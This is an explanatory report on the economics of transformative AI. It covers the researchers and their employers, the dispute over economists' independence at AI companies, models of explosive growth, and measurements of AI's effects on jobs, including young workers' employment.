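# Who leads research on the economics of transformative AI, and what they argue

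## Who leads the work, who employs them, and what they study

The economics of transformative AI is a young field that studies what would happen to growth, jobs and income if AI could do most of the work people do now. A small group of economists leads it. Some hold posts at universities and policy institutes, and a growing number work for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of their work addresses one of three questions: whether AI could make economies grow many times faster than they do today, how many workers will lose their jobs to AI (economists call this displacement), and what governments or companies should do about either.

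### The basic terms

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda for the field, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal use Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI: AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, over a much shorter time. This defines transformative AI by its effect, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to match people across nearly all cognitive work. If firms took decades to adopt an AGI, it would change little in its early years, and a system well short of AGI could still transform the economy if it did enough of the right work.

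Putting a number on "transformative" is harder. The investor Vinod Khosla suggested the point at which AI can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any such threshold is flawed because the list of human tasks keeps changing. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the work people did in 1800. The researchers would rather watch a set of indicators, including wages, interest rates and the computing power that goes into AI.

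Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task from an instance, such as reviewing one particular contract. The distinction matters because firms adopt AI instance by instance. A law office, for example, might give its routine leases to an AI system while a lawyer still reads the merger agreements.

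Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses the example of a nurse, with tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor list. Her tasks include making rounds, drawing blood, triaging incoming patients, charting vital signs and ordering supplies for the ward. AI cannot bathe a patient, so she still does that herself. It can help her draft discharge instructions or plan the shift's care schedule. This is augmentation, where the worker still does the task, but faster or better. AI may also chart the vital signs and order the supplies by itself, which is automation. The job also gains new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system triages patients. The nurse keeps her job, though her day looks different. Other occupations may not fare as well, depending on how many of their tasks AI takes over and whether new tasks replace them as quickly.

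What AI can do is only part of what decides whether a task is automated in this sense. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, each instance goes to whichever does it more cheaply, a person or a machine. Write *w* for the wage and *r* for the cost of renting a unit of capital, which here includes AI. Write *a* for the amount of the task that one unit of labor completes and *b* for the amount that one unit of capital completes. The price of the work is then

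min(*w*/*a*, *r*/*b*).

A lawyer who earns $100 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour costs $50 per review. If an AI system can do the review for $60, the lawyer keeps the work, however capable the system is. If the system can do it for $40, the work goes to the system.

Whether AI automates or augments work also depends on whose job is being considered. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, the economist Jason Furman asked Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, whether an AI model that replaced Furman's research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory answered that it would augment Furman and displace the assistant, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

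The last basic term is the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In the United States it is about 60 cents of each dollar by Anthropic's figures, and the other 40 go to the owners of capital. Workers' pay can rise even as the labor share falls. Suppose an economy grows from $100 to $150 while the labor share drops from 60 to 50 percent. Workers' income rises from $60 to $75, but owners' income rises much faster, from $40 to $75. Many of the economists in this field worry about that difference in growth.

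### Who holds which post

The table is current as of December 2026. Where a person's start date is uncertain, it gives a date by which they were in the post.

| Organization | Person | Post | Date | Home university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Peter McCrory | Chief economist | In post by September 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | Anton Korinek | Heads research on transformative AI | Hire announced March 2026 | Virginia (on leave) |
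| Anthropic | Chad Jones | Economist | Since June 30, 2026 | Stanford (on leave) |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark | Heads the Anthropic Institute | Since March 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | Ronnie Chatterji | Chief economist | In post by July 2026 | Duke (on leave) |
| Google DeepMind | Alex Imas | Building a research program on the economics of AGI | In post by July 2026 | Chicago (on leave) |
| EconTAI initiative | Anton Korinek | Faculty co-director | In post in September 2026 | Virginia |
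| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Erik Brynjolfsson | Head of the lab | – | Stanford |
| Epoch AI | Jaime Sevilla | Current title unconfirmed | With Epoch in 2026 | – |
| Google (company-wide), Microsoft, GovAI, IAPS | Current economics lead unconfirmed | – | – | – |

Four of these posts are at Anthropic. In March 2026 the company opened the Anthropic Institute, an in-house think tank led by co-founder Jack Clark. It began with about 30 people from three existing teams, including the economics team, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic announced the same day that it had hired Korinek and Zoë Hitzig. Hitzig had studied AI's economic effects at OpenAI and now connects the economics work to the way Anthropic trains its models. Korinek became known for studying financial crises and turned to AI in 2015, as Cole (2026) recounts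 in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. His research now aims to find ways of spreading the gains from AGI broadly and to build economic models that can describe an economy with AGI.

McCrory's team publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's Claude models, and studies Anthropic's own choices. McCrory told the Harvard audience that he wants to test whether the company can steer its technology toward helping workers and away from replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said. Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in July 2026. The trust can appoint members of the company's board, and Quartz (2026) reports that the trust's members hold no equity in Anthropic.

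At OpenAI, Chatterji is the senior economist. Pamela Mishkin led the company's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026.

Google DeepMind's program is newer. In a note of November 5, 2026, Alex Imas described its first project, with Andrew Koh and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They ask why AI agents have improved so fast while the wider economy has barely changed. They argue that people have been looking at the lone agent, while economies change through competition between organizations. An organization needs agents that are good at individual skills and can also work together, but few benchmarks measure teamwork. They expect AI's effects to show up in wages before employment.

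Outside the companies, Virginia's EconTAI (the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative) does research and runs scenario-planning workshops for faculty and students in every field. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks trends in AI and models their economic effects. Jaime Sevilla, who works there, regularly takes part in policy debates. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* includes his praise of one detailed plan for managing AI as the most accelerationist yet. GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) and IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) are policy institutes that work on AI more broadly.

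Korinek's affiliations have changed, and some web pages that list them are out of date. Some still list him as GovAI's economics lead, and the research agenda gave GovAI as his second affiliation. But the title slide of his Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (2026), lists only Virginia, EconTAI and the Anthropic Institute. His profile at Virginia's business school, UVA Darden's *Anton Korinek*, is also out of date. It lists him as a member of Anthropic's advisory council but omits his job at the company.

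### How the field formed

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American network of academic economists, held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb edited the resulting book, published in 2019. The book dealt mainly with narrow systems, each good at one kind of task, although the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had told the conference he thought computers would eventually be able to do almost everything people can.

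By 2024 the focus had shifted to transformative AI, which was the subject of a workshop at Asilomar in California that March. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal drew on the workshop for their research agenda, which covers nine areas, including growth, income distribution, geopolitics, AI safety, and how people would keep a sense of purpose if machines did most of the paid work.

The same three economists then brought the field together at an NBER conference at Stanford in September 2025. Brynjolfsson asked the speakers to assume that AI of this kind exists and work out what follows for their own specialty, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. The conference produced sixteen papers. In one, Pascual Restrepo finds that the labor share heads toward zero in an economy with AGI. In another, Ben Jones (a different economist from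 Chad Jones) finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. Both findings concern what would happen if such AI arrived. The speakers were not asked how likely that is, or when it might happen.

Under NBER rules, contributors to the volume may analyze policies but not recommend them, so recommendations have to be published elsewhere, often under a company's name. Anthropic published an Economic Policy Framework in June 2026, and the DeepMind Institute, a publishing platform started by Google and Google DeepMind researchers, carries an essay in which Julian Jacobs and Imas weigh eleven policies. Many of the same people appear in both places, including Chatterji, Hitzig and Korinek, who all wrote chapters for the NBER volume.

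### Where the money comes from

Catherine Tucker and Avi Goldfarb lead the NBER initiative behind the Stanford conference. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft fund the initiative, and Brynjolfsson's lab at Stanford paid for work on the research agenda. So even academic research in the field has received some money from a technology company, though funding an initiative is different from paying a researcher's salary.

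Anthropic is now also a large funder of outside research. It launched its Economic Futures Program in the summer of 2025 with grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for empirical studies, plus $5,000 in credits for using Claude, and asked recipients to share their findings within six months. These small, short grants suited a doctoral student or a single professor with a good dataset. Anthropic also planned symposia with Georgetown University in Washington and the London School of Economics.

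A year later, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) committed $200 million, mostly to projects of $5 million to $30 million each, and ruled out direct grants below $1 million. The money would pay for about seven to 40 projects of that size. Anthropic says it found many small grants hard to manage and expects to learn more from large trials. The fund will pay for field experiments on how firms introduce AI, retraining programs, new kinds of income support, ways of giving workers a stake in AI's profits, and public jobs and services. Only universities, research institutes and nonprofits with a record of running large experiments may apply. Individuals may lead a project only through their institution.

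Anthropic also takes outside advice from its Economic Advisory Council. It announced the council on April 28, 2025, to advise on AI's effects on labor markets and growth and to suggest research for the Economic Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications*. The ten original members included Tyler Cowen of George Mason University and Oeindrila Dube of the University of Chicago. Ioana Marinescu, a labor economist at the University of Pennsylvania, also serves on it. Korinek, a founding member, took no pay to keep his independence as a researcher, as Hendrick reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*. Less than eleven months later, Anthropic announced that it had hired him.

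### The dispute over independence

Google and Anthropic hired Korinek, Jones and Imas within a few months, as Tiku (2026) describes in the Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*. Tiku says all three were hired since May, but SiliconANGLE (2026) had reported Korinek's move on March 11. The companies can offer better pay, perhaps stock, a great deal of computing power, and data that nobody outside them can see. All three professors are on leave and can return to their universities. Jones also joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July 2026, and Anthropic says he did so as an independent expert.

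The bluntest critic in the article is Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa. He compares an economist at an AI company to a scientist at Exxon, who could not expect to write freely about climate change. Carson told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish. He would not name the firms, so outsiders cannot check his account. But he chairs a political fundraising committee backed by Anthropic and by employees of other leading AI firms, and it is hard to see what he would gain by inventing the story.

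Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, worries that researchers who hope to be hired by Anthropic one day may avoid questions or recommendations that would hurt their chances. This would be very hard to measure, since the papers never get written. Casper has said publicly that he will never work for a large technology company, but he would accept AI companies' money if it came through a third party. Federal science funding is uncertain, and he finds it difficult to do AI research without some money from these companies.

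Molly Kinder, formerly of the Brookings Institution and now head of a new organization on AI and workers, is more hopeful about the hires themselves. She expects the professors to push for the release of more data, and says that Anthropic has been open with its own. But she worries that few people both understand the technology and have the public's trust, so if three of them can no longer speak freely, there are not many others to take their place.

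Mishkin, an insider who pressed OpenAI to share its data on how people use ChatGPT, argues that such data cannot show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. Predicting that would require watching the client company redesign its workflow. She also thinks that AI companies dwell on a future in which machines do everyone's work and pay too little attention to nearer harms such as worse jobs.

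The companies reply that the public needs their research. Google's spokesperson, Michael Appel, said that decision makers need more research and data to respond to what is actually happening. Clark has said that Anthropic's research improves the world's data even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Chatterji argues that publishing quickly lets policymakers act while they still have time.

Some of the published work supports Clark. In the most extreme of the 2030 scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published under Anthropic's name, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, which one would not expect Anthropic to publish if the Exxon comparison held. Mishkin might answer that such a scenario also makes the technology look powerful. The team sent a draft to outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and Anthropic published several objections it had not yet addressed.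 Some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

The economists also attach disclaimers. Korinek and colleagues state that their views are their own and not necessarily Anthropic's, and the DeepMind Institute's essays carry a similar notice about Google. Such a disclaimer shows whose opinions a paper contains, but not who chose the topic or whether a manager could have blocked its publication. In the replies that Tiku reports, no company says whether its economists need permission to publish.

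## Whether AI could cause explosive economic growth

The US economy grows by about 2 percent a year, which doubles its output every 35 years. Explosive growth is many times faster. Economists often set the threshold at 30 percent a year, which would double output in under three years. In the more extreme case of a singularity, growth would keep accelerating until output became infinite at a finite date.

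Doubling times show the difference. Suppose output doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 20 years, which is a singularity. Now suppose the second doubling takes half of ten years, the third takes a third of ten years, the fourth a quarter, and so on. Growth still accelerates forever, but the total time increases without limit, so output never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws attention to this neglected intermediate kind of growth and finds that a singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. No real economy could produce infinite output, so in practice a singularity in a model means extremely fast growth until some limit outside the model stops it.

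Much of the current debate goes back to two reports for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a growth model to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years, and the fitted curve reached infinity within decades. In the second report, from 2021, Tom Davidson asked what could make growth accelerate again. For most of history, new ideas let the world feed more people, who had more ideas. That loop weakened once richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because more ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson estimated a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time to bring 30 percent annual growth by 2100.

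### If AI automates research

The case for explosive growth through automated research rests on four premises:

1. AI becomes able to do most or all of the research that produces better AI.
2. Better AI adds research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find.
3. The gains spread, because AI also improves chips and other technologies, and a richer economy can pay for more of both.
4. Nothing that still needs people, or simply takes time, holds the rest back.

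Some people close to the technology expect AI to do AI research soon. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when such a loop would speed up and when it would fizzle out. Korinek is one of the paper's four authors. A version with only one sector shows the logic. Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *R* the research effort that goes into improving it, and suppose that

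growth rate of *S* = *R*^λ / *S*^β.

Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If people do all the research, *R* grows only as fast as the research workforce, and software settles into steady growth. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* grows in proportion to *S*, so the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. If AI does only a share *f* of the research tasks, growth accelerates if *f*λ is larger than β. If λ is 25 percent larger than β, for example, AI would have to do more than 80 percent of the research for growth to accelerate.

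The full model has more feedback loops, so the threshold for explosive growth is lower. Progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research and more chips. Growth accelerates if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, the four economists put the threshold at 13 percent of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. Automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. Automation matters most in hardware research, where diminishing returns have been much weaker than elsewhere.

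The four economists call growth "explosive" if it keeps accelerating, however slow it is at first. They say an economy just past the 13 percent threshold might take many decades to reach its singularity.

Korinek told Cole that a singularity could come "within as little as three years" of full automation of AI research. The paper's abstract gives six years, from a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Both periods begin when AI takes over the research, so if that happened at the end of 2028, they would end in 2031 and 2034. The simulation is also based on recent trends in AI progress, which has been rapid. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012.

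The simulation's most important assumption is about how tasks combine. Doubling the output of AI's tasks always raises total output by the same percentage, however far the human tasks have fallen behind. Economists call this Cobb-Douglas aggregation. It rules out bottlenecks because enough progress on some tasks can make up for any shortage in others. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this, and they believe that bottlenecks are important. They find that growth can still explode when the model includes bottlenecks, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

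Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that standard models wrongly assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. A million AI researchers would likewise be useful only if they avoided repeating each other's work and could combine their results.

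Trammell still thinks automated research would probably produce an explosion. Its timing depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If they fall somewhat behind, the explosion comes more slowly, and if they fall far behind, growth may rise to a higher rate and stay there. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find where extra agents mostly duplicate work. Hardly anyone has studied this.

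Even people who take the loop seriously are unsure that software alone could sustain acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for making more chips. These estimates are judgments that draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, so they are not independent support for Davidson's paper. The scenarios that Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote for Anthropic are more cautious. They have AI adding less than 1 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, though the team says this is probably a lower bound.

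### If AI replaces labor in general

AI might cause explosive growth without automating research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research alone might not. Korinek calls these two channels self-reproducing and self-improving machines, respectively.

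In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that explosive growth is possible. The argument from self-reproducing machines is that AI could remove the limit labor places on growth. A firm that doubles both its workers and its machines can roughly double its output, but one that doubles only its machines soon has nobody to run them. Labor limits a country's growth in the same way, because a country can build machines quickly but can't build workers. If AI and robots could do everything workers do, investment could expand the workforce just as it expands the stock of machines, and the limit would disappear. The argument also assumes that the owners of the machines reinvest enough of their earnings and that the supply of land, energy and raw materials keeps up.

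How fast such an economy would grow is a matter of simple arithmetic:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

A country that saves 25 percent of its output and owns capital worth 3.5 years of output adds 25/3.5, or about 7 percent, to its capital each year. If 5 percent of the capital wears out annually, growth is about 2 percent. This is roughly the current US rate, so replacing workers does not by itself make growth explosive. If each unit of capital produced twice as much, growth would be about 9 percent. To reach 30 percent at the same saving rate, each unit would have to produce almost five times as much as it does now.

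Saving could also rise. With no workers to pay, the owners of capital would receive all of the country's output. In Korinek's slides, the return on capital in such an economy equals output per unit of capital minus depreciation, or about 24 percent a year with the figures above. A return that high would give people a strong reason to save. If the owners reinvested everything and consumed nothing, the economy would also grow by 24 percent a year, even without any improvement in its machines.

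This arithmetic gives a steady growth rate, however high. A singularity would require output per unit of capital to keep rising, which takes research. In practice, the two routes would probably operate at the same time.

Epoch AI turned the argument into a simulation. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Besiroglu, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who all worked on it, also founded Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to automate all work.

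Mechanize's founders hold that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary jobs across the economy, and a smaller part from automating research. Their company's prospects depend on this being right. The view is plausible because the United States spends about 3.5 percent of its output on research and development, and about 60 percent on workers' pay. But research can matter far more than its share of spending, because a single idea can raise productivity in every firm that uses it.

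### The bottleneck objection

None of this shows up in the growth figures yet. "You can't really see AI anywhere yet," Korinek told Cole, referring to the economy as a whole, although investment in AI had grown two and a half times a year for two years. Chad Jones, who now works with Korinek at Anthropic, and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford give the strongest reason to expect the effect to stay small for a long time.

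Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat tasks as weak links. Production needs all of them, so the tasks that improve slowly hold back total output. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, essentially all of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, even though the machines already in use kept improving.

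When Jones and Tonetti run their model forward, growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5 percent a year or more. Yet output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19 percent higher by 2060. In one version of the model, machines end up doing every task and the economy reaches a singularity. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. The two versions look very similar for the first 75 years, so an economy could be heading toward a singularity without anyone alive today noticing much.

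Jones and Tonetti warn that the paper's numbers are likely to change. They asked ChatGPT how many tasks each industry had automated, and they call this the weak link in their results. They also calibrate their economic model to past automation, whereas people who expect explosive growth think AI will not follow that pattern.

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is lower still, at less than 0.1 percentage points a year added to productivity growth over a decade, as Jones and Tonetti report. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points, which would make the economy only about 7 percent larger after ten years than it would be without AI. Both estimates cover a single decade, so they don't show what would happen if AI later did nearly all work.

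A small model shows why bottlenecks matter so much, and when they would stop mattering. Suppose labor is the only input and people can move freely between tasks. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, is 0.5. Now let AI do a share *s* of all tasks in unlimited amounts. Total output becomes

1/(1 − *s*)²

times what it was. One factor of 1/(1 − *s*) comes from workers, who leave the tasks that AI has taken over and crowd into the rest. The other appears because total output in this model is the harmonic mean of the output of all tasks, an average that low values drag down, and AI's tasks no longer drag it down at all.

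| Share of tasks AI does | Output multiplied by | Growth per year if this takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4 | 7.2% |
| 90% | 100 | 26% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 58% |

Skeptics can point to the first row. If AI did 30 percent of all work in unlimited amounts, output would double once, and further growth would depend on the tasks people still do. Those who expect explosive growth can point to the last two rows, because most of the gain comes when AI does nearly all the work. Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by another hundred. Both sides can accept the model and still disagree about future growth, because skeptics expect AI to stall at a modest share of tasks, while the others expect it to take over nearly all of them within a few decades.

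The result also depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is 0.8, AI doing 30 percent of tasks would multiply output by six. If it is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, unlimited productivity on any share of tasks would make output infinite. This helps explain how Davidson and colleagues get a threshold as low as 13 percent. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labor, a related but different measure.

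### How well AI agents work together

Imas, Koh and Legg develop their point about teamwork among AI agents in an essay, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), and model it mathematically in a paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). Greater skill at particular tasks, which they call competence, raises a firm's output per worker at any size. Better coordination lets the firm grow larger before meetings, lost details and conflicting goals cancel out the gains.

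In their worked example, the best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers, where *c* is the average coordination ability of its members. The best size is six at 0.75, the value they give most people in the example, and would be 34 at 0.95. Above 1 there is no best size, because output per worker always rises as the firm grows.

The example also shows how people could compete with a more capable AI. Six coders who write badly produce 5.0 units each in a firm with only coders. In mixed teams with six writers who code badly, each person produces 13.8 units, without anyone's skills improving. When two coordinators join, they earn 2.41 each, compared with 0.70 working alone, even though they are the weakest at both coding and writing. Such a team could still outperform an AI that beats the average person on tests of individual skill.

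Copies of an AI model currently coordinate badly, even though they can share their complete working notes and have no competing career interests. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and in which adding agents cut performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent.

If AI agents did pass the threshold, the model predicts a sudden change. Firms might first shrink, as managers learn to do more with AI agents and fewer people, and then be replaced by giant firms staffed mostly by AI. An economy that had changed little would therefore be weak evidence that no transformation was coming. Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts, and they study firms and wages rather than the growth rate. But the need to coordinate affects both routes to explosive growth, because it would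 limit how many AI researchers could usefully work at once, as Trammell argues, and how much an economy would gain from building millions more AI workers.

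## How much labor AI displaces, and how it is measured

Workers could lose their jobs to AI even if growth never becomes explosive. To judge how many, it helps to distinguish four quantities: the work AI could do (exposure), the work people use it for, the jobs it has already eliminated, and the jobs it may yet eliminate. These can differ widely. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) reports that AI could affect 90 percent of the work in the jobs OpenAI considers easiest to automate. ChatGPT use covers about 24 percent of that work, and unemployment in the group rose by only 0.3 percentage points in two years.

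### Exposure

Much of the research on exposure builds on *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Pamela Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time needed for each task on the O*NET list without making the result worse. The team estimated that about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed in this sense, and about 19 percent had at least half. These figures are not predictions of job loss, because a task counts as exposed whether the model would replace the worker or only save the worker time.

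Economists still use the 2023 ratings, but Richmond, who works at OpenAI, argues that exposure alone is too crude a measure to show which jobs AI will disrupt first. The framework therefore adds two questions about each of 921 occupations, which cover nearly all US employment.

Whether AI displaces workers depends partly on whether the work still needs a person, for physical, legal or personal reasons. Court reporters, for example, are among the workers most exposed to AI by some measures, but most jurisdictions still require a human to certify each transcript.

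Employment also depends on how much more of the work customers would buy if it became cheaper. Suppose AI cuts the labor behind each unit of work by 10 percent, and the price falls by as much. If customers then buy 5 percent more, employment falls by 5.5 percent, because 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945. If they buy 15 percent more, employment rises by 3.5 percent.

Richmond sorts the occupations into four groups and compares them with data on ChatGPT use and unemployment. The example jobs in the table come from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

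| Group | Share of US jobs | Examples | Work AI could affect | Work that ChatGPT use covers | Unemployment, early 2024 and early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers | 90% | 24% | 3.3%, 3.6% |
| Likely to reorganize | 24% | Lawyers, teachers | 67% | 15% | 2.9%, 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, financial advisers | 72% | 23% | 3.5%, 3.8% |
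| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, roofers | 27% | 6% | 4.5%, 5.1% |

The percentages make the sorting look more precise than it is. OpenAI used its own models to judge which occupations need a person and how demand would respond to a price cut, and Richmond calls the demand figures rough indicators. Richmond lists software developers among the occupations where a lower price would raise demand the most, which points to growth. But OpenAI's shorter account gives them as an example of a job likely to reorganize, a group in which employment may decline.

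The groups haven't predicted unemployment so far either, since it rose most in the jobs that AI is least able to do. Richmond describes the groups as a map of where pressure may appear first, so the 18 percent in the top row is not an estimate of how many jobs will disappear.

### Use

For the Anthropic Economic Index, Claude classifies a sample of its conversations with users and matches each one to a task on the O*NET list. It also labels the conversation as automation if the user hands over the whole task, or as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. Korinek and colleagues report from a 2025 edition that about half of the use in Anthropic's chat app looks like automation. The figure is about three quarters when companies connect Claude to their own software, where often nobody is working with it.

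Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used these data to measure "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people use Claude significantly at work. The measure gives assistance half the weight of automation. With data from late 2025, the average was 22 percent in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), 1 percent in all others, and 14 percent overall. Once people use Claude enough for a task, the measure counts all the time that workers spend on that task, including the time of those who never use Claude, so the overall figure does not mean that Claude did 14 percent of the country's work.

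Usage data can also exaggerate how much AI helps. An estimate from Claude conversations implies that AI makes people about five times as productive at a task. Korinek and colleagues assume a current gain of only 35 to 57 percent, based on workplace trials and firms ahead in using AI.

Mishkin argues that usage data can also miss outsourced workers whom AI is about to replace. Suppose an American insurer pays a call center in Manila to answer customers' calls. The workers there may never use Claude, while the insurer's engineers build an AI system to take the calls. Only the engineers' programming would appear in the usage data.

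OpenAI's figures support her. In a sample of work messages from business users, *Work at the Frontier* classifies only 21.8 percent as tasks from the user's own occupation. Another 16.8 percent belong to a different occupation, and the rest are generic tasks such as writing emails. If a marketing manager has ChatGPT write a program, the program may reduce a developer's work, or it may be one that nobody would have paid a developer to write. Heavy use in Richmond's table doesn't by itself show whether an occupation will shrink either, because ChatGPT use is almost as high in the jobs that could grow with AI as in those at higher risk of automation.

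### Job loss so far

The most detailed evidence on actual employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They use records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The economists sort occupations into five groups by their exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* and track employment in each group, by age, from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

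They find no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 percent of these young workers were out of work.

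Firms have not been firing more young people either. The rate at which young workers leave or lose exposed jobs has fallen since 2022. Firms are hiring fewer of them, which is not strictly displacement because no one loses a job. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, also attributes the decline mainly to fewer young people moving straight into work from outside the labor force. It estimates that AI has had only a slight effect on total unemployment.

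The decline has continued. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the figures every month, and ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, reported the July 2026 results in a post of the same name. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent lower than a year before, the 34th consecutive month of decline. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment has fallen by 4.5 percent a year for young women and 2.5 percent a year for young men since ChatGPT came out.

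The best evidence that AI contributes to the decline in young people's employment comes from combining the payroll data with the Economic Index. Their employment has declined in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate work, but not consistently in those where people use it as an assistant. The link with automation is also weaker among older workers. Interest rates or a slump in the technology industry would not obviously produce that pattern, and the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms.

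The gap in young people's employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI is about 18 percentage points. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates cuts the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. This could mean that something else has hurt young graduates, such as the pandemic's effect on their schooling. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

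Timing is another difficulty, because exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and their relative position began to worsen before ChatGPT existed. The relative position of young workers in these jobs has fallen roughly 30 points since mid-2020. Of that decline, 13 points only reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took it below its 2018 and 2019 level.

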